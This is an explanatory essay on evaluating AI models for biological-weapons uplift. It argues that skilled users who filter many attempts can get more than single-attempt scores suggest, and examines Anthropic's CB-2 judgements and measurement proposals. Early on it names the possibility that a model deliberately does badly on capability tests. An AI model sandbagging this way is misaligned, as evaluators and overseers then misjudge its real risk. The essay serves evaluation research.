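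The developer also has to choose how to run the tests. The template allows fully automatic tests, automatic tests with some human oversight, and experiments in which people use the model. In an automatic test, nobody uses their judgement to filter the outputs. In an experiment with people, the result depends on who takes part, and Goemans and colleagues want participants to match real attackers in skill and determination. They also point out that a technically skilled attacker could achieve more by building an automated agent around the model than by chatting with it.

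Finally, the developer has to claim that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways the tests could fail to do this. The testers might not try hard enough, or the model might deliberately do badly. They assume, without offering evidence, that these cover all the main possibilities. The most demanding standard they describe involves better prompts, tools, supporting software and fine-tuning. They don't mention repeated sampling with selection, although they say that testers should ideally continue until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. Even a tester who met that standard would measure the model alone, without the knowledge that a skilled user has and the model lacks.

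### The objection as a defeater

In the template's terms, the defeater could read as follows:

A person who can check the model's outputs without too much time or expense could generate many, discard the failures and perform at the level of a more capable attacker, even though the model scores below that level on single attempts.

A developer can answer the defeater by showing that one of the four premises of the argument from filtering is false for every plausible user in the scenario. The developer might show that correct answers almost never appear, that users can't recognise them, that checking answers takes too many resources, or that a failed attempt would end the project.

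If the defeater applied to every score above zero, no developer could answer it, because there might always be some unusually gifted person. A critic should therefore describe a user, how that user would check the model's answers, and roughly what resources checking would take. "A programmer with a spare machine to test on" is specific enough to investigate. But a safety case starts by presuming that the model is unsafe, so the developer also has to look for such users.

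Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could give each claim a probability instead of treating it as true. If a developer is 90% confident about each of the four parts that filtering affects, and the doubts are independent, its confidence in all four together is about 66%.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider low scores on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds very little risk, and high scores ambiguous, because benchmarks leave out much of the real work. Their reading of low scores is reasonable for a model working alone, or for a user who depends on it completely, because a model that fails a simplified version of a task will probably fail the full version. But a skilled user contributes something to the full task that the test did not include.

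A low score can also be as good as an expert's. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in their own specialities. A model that scored 22% would do about as well as these experts, even though nearly four in five of its answers would be wrong.

### When a low score does support inability

A low score is good evidence of inability if the model never gives a correct answer in very many varied attempts. At 95% confidence, 10 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, 100 failures with up to 3%, and 1,000 with up to 0.3%. To be 95% confident that a user who makes ten attempts has less than a 5% chance of getting a correct answer, a developer needs about 600 attempts at that task, all of them failures. The attempts should use differently worded requests, because one unlucky wording can make a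 model fail every time.

Testing 600 attempts may be practical with automatic marking. If an expert needs half an hour to mark each answer, marking all 600 takes 300 hours for a single task. The acceptable chance of success also depends on how many people might try. If a thousand people each had a 5% chance, about 50 of them would get a correct answer.

A low score is also reassuring if checking an answer is as hard as producing one. A developer could test this by giving suitably trained people a mix of the model's correct and incorrect answers, and recording how long they take to judge each answer and how often they judge correctly. If judging an answer takes them as long as working it out themselves, or if they accept wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, filtering the model's answers helps them very little. The wrong answers have to come from the model being tested, because some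 models' mistakes are much easier to spot than others'.

Slow or expensive tests have a similar effect. A harmless example is designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, models can help people design binders much faster on a computer, but laboratory tests of the designs still take weeks. Slow tests delay people with little equipment much more than they delay well-funded organisations, which can test many designs at once.

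Computer predictions can replace some laboratory tests, and models are getting better at making them. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge and reasoning, the model did better than a standard protein-prediction program. Anthropic notes that such predictions could be used to filter candidates so that a larger share of experiments succeed. A developer whose argument relies on testing being slow would have to redo that part of the argument as these filters improve.

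The last condition is that no plausible user both needs help and can check the answers. This would hold if experts didn't need a model and novices couldn't judge its answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases disclosed in September in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that state-backed research groups were among the users. Such research doesn't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, and the cases don't measure how much Claude helped. But they show that trained scientists bring risky biological work to a model, so a developer needs evidence before leaving them out of the threat scenarios.

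### Anthropic's judgement about rare expertise

The best current models no longer get low scores on many of the tests that developers use for biological risk. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the laboratory troubleshooting test where experts averaged 22.1%. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Any claim that such a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs other evidence.

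Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and relies on safeguards to keep that risk low. It makes an inability argument only for CB-2. In September 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of that threshold.

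Anthropic changed the meaning of CB-2 during the year. In April, it defined CB-2 as significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a literal reading of this definition, because they made such teams generally more productive. It said it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert and would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold among its changes.

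The new wording fits Anthropic's stated purpose better, but it leaves out much of what a skilled user could gain. A model that made a team of competent biologists twice as fast without replacing any rare specialist would not meet the threshold. Anthropic has not ruled this out. In April it was uncertain how far Mythos Preview might speed up people who already had the expertise. In June it repeated this for Claude Sonnet 5 and called the CB-2 judgement for Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. A model found to fall short of CB-2 could therefore still give skilled people substantial uplift.

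### Could a skilled user supply the missing judgement?

Anthropic gives four reasons for its decision on Mythos 5.1. The model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new. Its strategic judgement was poor, so it developed weak proposals instead of challenging them and overlooked how errors build up over a long project. It sometimes misreported the findings of published studies. It also presented guesses as firm figures or drew up plans that ignored the limits it had been told about.

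A skilled user could correct some of these errors. They can easily reject a plan that needs more staff or laboratory space than their team has. If they know the field, they can catch a misreported study by reading the original, although checking every claim this way takes time. Anthropic notes that participants already had to use their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation when the model went beyond the literature.

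Anthropic's science fellows had a similar experience when they joined the testing. They found that the model criticized weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, but that they needed their own knowledge of the subject to ask useful questions. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible, even though the model had helped.

Filtering helps much less with the shortage of new ideas, because the model kept returning to the same design. Anthropic reports that better prompts and supporting software reduced the weaknesses somewhat, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. This is the best evidence for its conclusion, but it would be stronger with numbers, because "rarely" could mean one good idea in 50 or one in 5,000. At five minutes per idea, an expert would need about four hours on average to find a good one at the first rate and more than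 400 hours at the second.

Weakness in strategic judgement is the hardest kind to assess. The argument for inability holds if only a world-leading specialist can tell which of the model's plans would work, because a team without one cannot filter the plans and a team with one has less need of the model. But if an ordinary specialist can recognise a workable plan that they could not have devised, that specialist and the model together might do the work of the world-leading one.

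In April, external experts who inspected ten plans written with Mythos Preview found technical gaps in even the best ones, so some people can find flaws by reading. But rejecting a flawed plan is easier than establishing that another will work, and Anthropic describes this kind of research as difficult to verify. In its crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5.1, graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', which suggests that teams can sometimes manage without the rarest knowledge, at least in written work.

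A more direct experiment would have competent specialists choose among many plans from the model for a harmless task of similar difficulty. More senior experts would then judge the chosen plans without knowing how they were selected. Until somebody does this, the four weaknesses are much stronger evidence that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rarest experts than that it adds little to a trained team.

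### How much rests on a few experts

An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision depends too heavily on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have contributed to the main assessments, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, although it had arranged outside checks in other areas.

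Small panels are especially likely to miss users who gain an unusual amount. Suppose one expert in ten would find the model as valuable as a world-leading colleague. A panel of three would include no such person 73% of the time, and a panel of nine would include none 39% of the time. In April, Anthropic said it would treat the highest rating from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability. This rule guards against one eccentric score, but misuse may require only one person who gets exceptional help. With more experts, Anthropic could tell an eccentric score from a rare but real gain.

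The reviewers also thought that one automatic test might understate what the model can do. The task is to learn from measurements of RNA sequences, predict the scores of others and design new ones. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also ran a version with a longer time limit, twice the token budget and eight marked reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the shorter test had not shown the most it could do.

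In the same test, Anthropic ran the model eight times and compared its average score with the scores of 57 skilled people. The average exceeded the 75th percentile of those people, which met one benchmark. A higher benchmark requires the average to exceed the best person's score. On the prediction part, one of the eight runs beat the best person. A user who had set aside some of the measurements could use them to pick out a good run, so the best of several runs may be closer to what that user would get than the average is.

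Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November, after the model again did poorly at judging which ideas were new. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the teams that used it also had significant problems with the product and its tools, which the model did not necessarily cause. Better software might therefore eliminate some of the poor results without any change to the model.

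Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have led to a different one. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failures, and doubts that Anthropic's method will detect this in advance. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers commit beforehand to smaller steps, each with its own precautions, so that partial evidence leads to more caution. Anthropic already does part of this by giving Mythos 5 and 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than weaker models, without declaring that they had reached CB-2. But it chose those safeguards after seeing the results, and committing beforehand would leave less room for wishful thinking.

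### What evaluators could report

Several measurements could replace the single score. The table shows what they might look like for an imaginary model whose answers specialists check by reading them.

| Measurement | Imaginary result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 5% | Any gain from asking again |
| Coverage at 50 attempts | 92% | Mistakes in checking |
| Accuracy after specialists choose from up to 50 attempts | 48% | Users with other skills or tools |
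| Time to check one answer | 10 minutes | The cost of acting on a wrong one |
| Share of answers that are near misses | 20% | How long repairs take |
| Accuracy of the same specialists without the model | 40% | Time saved, unless testers record it |

A developer could make the model look almost useless by reporting only the 5%, while a critic who reported only the 92% would overstate how much it helps, because these specialists accept 5% of wrong answers as well as 90% of correct ones. The model raises their success rate by eight percentage points, from 40% when they work alone to 48%. It may also save them time, since they check about 11 answers before accepting one, which takes a little under two hours, and the work might otherwise take them a week.

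Overstating what users gain can also do harm, because a developer who relied on coverage alone might withhold a model that helps doctors or engineers but adds almost nothing to what a criminal could do. Coverage is more useful as an upper limit. If it stays near zero after thousands of varied attempts, selecting among single answers won't help anyone much, and the developer may not need the more expensive measurements.

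Testers can measure coverage automatically on many tasks and use specialists on a smaller sample. They should also report results task by task, since the average alone is ambiguous. They can record how long near misses take to repair, which partial-credit scores don't measure.

Developers can publish all of these figures without revealing dangerous details. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy about biological tests is justified, but they found that developers also omitted harmless information, such as the range of possible scores. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, participants without the model scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%, which nobody can reach if the scale stops at 100%. Without knowing the scale, a reader can't tell whether staying below the threshold means anything.

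### Models that anyone can download

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw such a model, because others can copy and redistribute it, and that monitoring may detect harm too late. No company is there to notice when someone makes the same suspicious request a thousand times. Only the user's computing power and patience limit the number of attempts, so a developer should measure coverage at many more attempts than it would for a model it runs itself.

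An inability argument for an open-weight model also has to allow for better checking in the future. For a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, a program published later that checks an answer in one second would cut the 250 hours of checking calculated earlier to 50 minutes.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so tests of closed models give some warning of what people will soon be able to download, but the amount of warning varies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. A government that planned for steady progress could have had much less time to prepare than it expected.

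A closed model's safety case does not automatically apply to an open-weight model that reaches the same capability later. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong biological and cyber safeguards, and to approved organisations as the less restricted Mythos 5.2. The developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not enforce safeguards on other people's computers, so it would need to show real inability or argue that the benefits outweigh the risk.

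Being behind does reduce a model's uplift in one respect, because a model adds little if people can already download one just as good. But a developer who compares each release only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative change. Ten releases that each improve performance by 10% together improve it by a factor of 2.6. In April, Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing its model with what people could achieve using 2023 tools.

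In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released any information about tests for biological risk. For a model with no published evidence, the first step is an ordinary test with a generous number of attempts. Even if the model scored low, an inability argument would still need evidence about who could check its answers.
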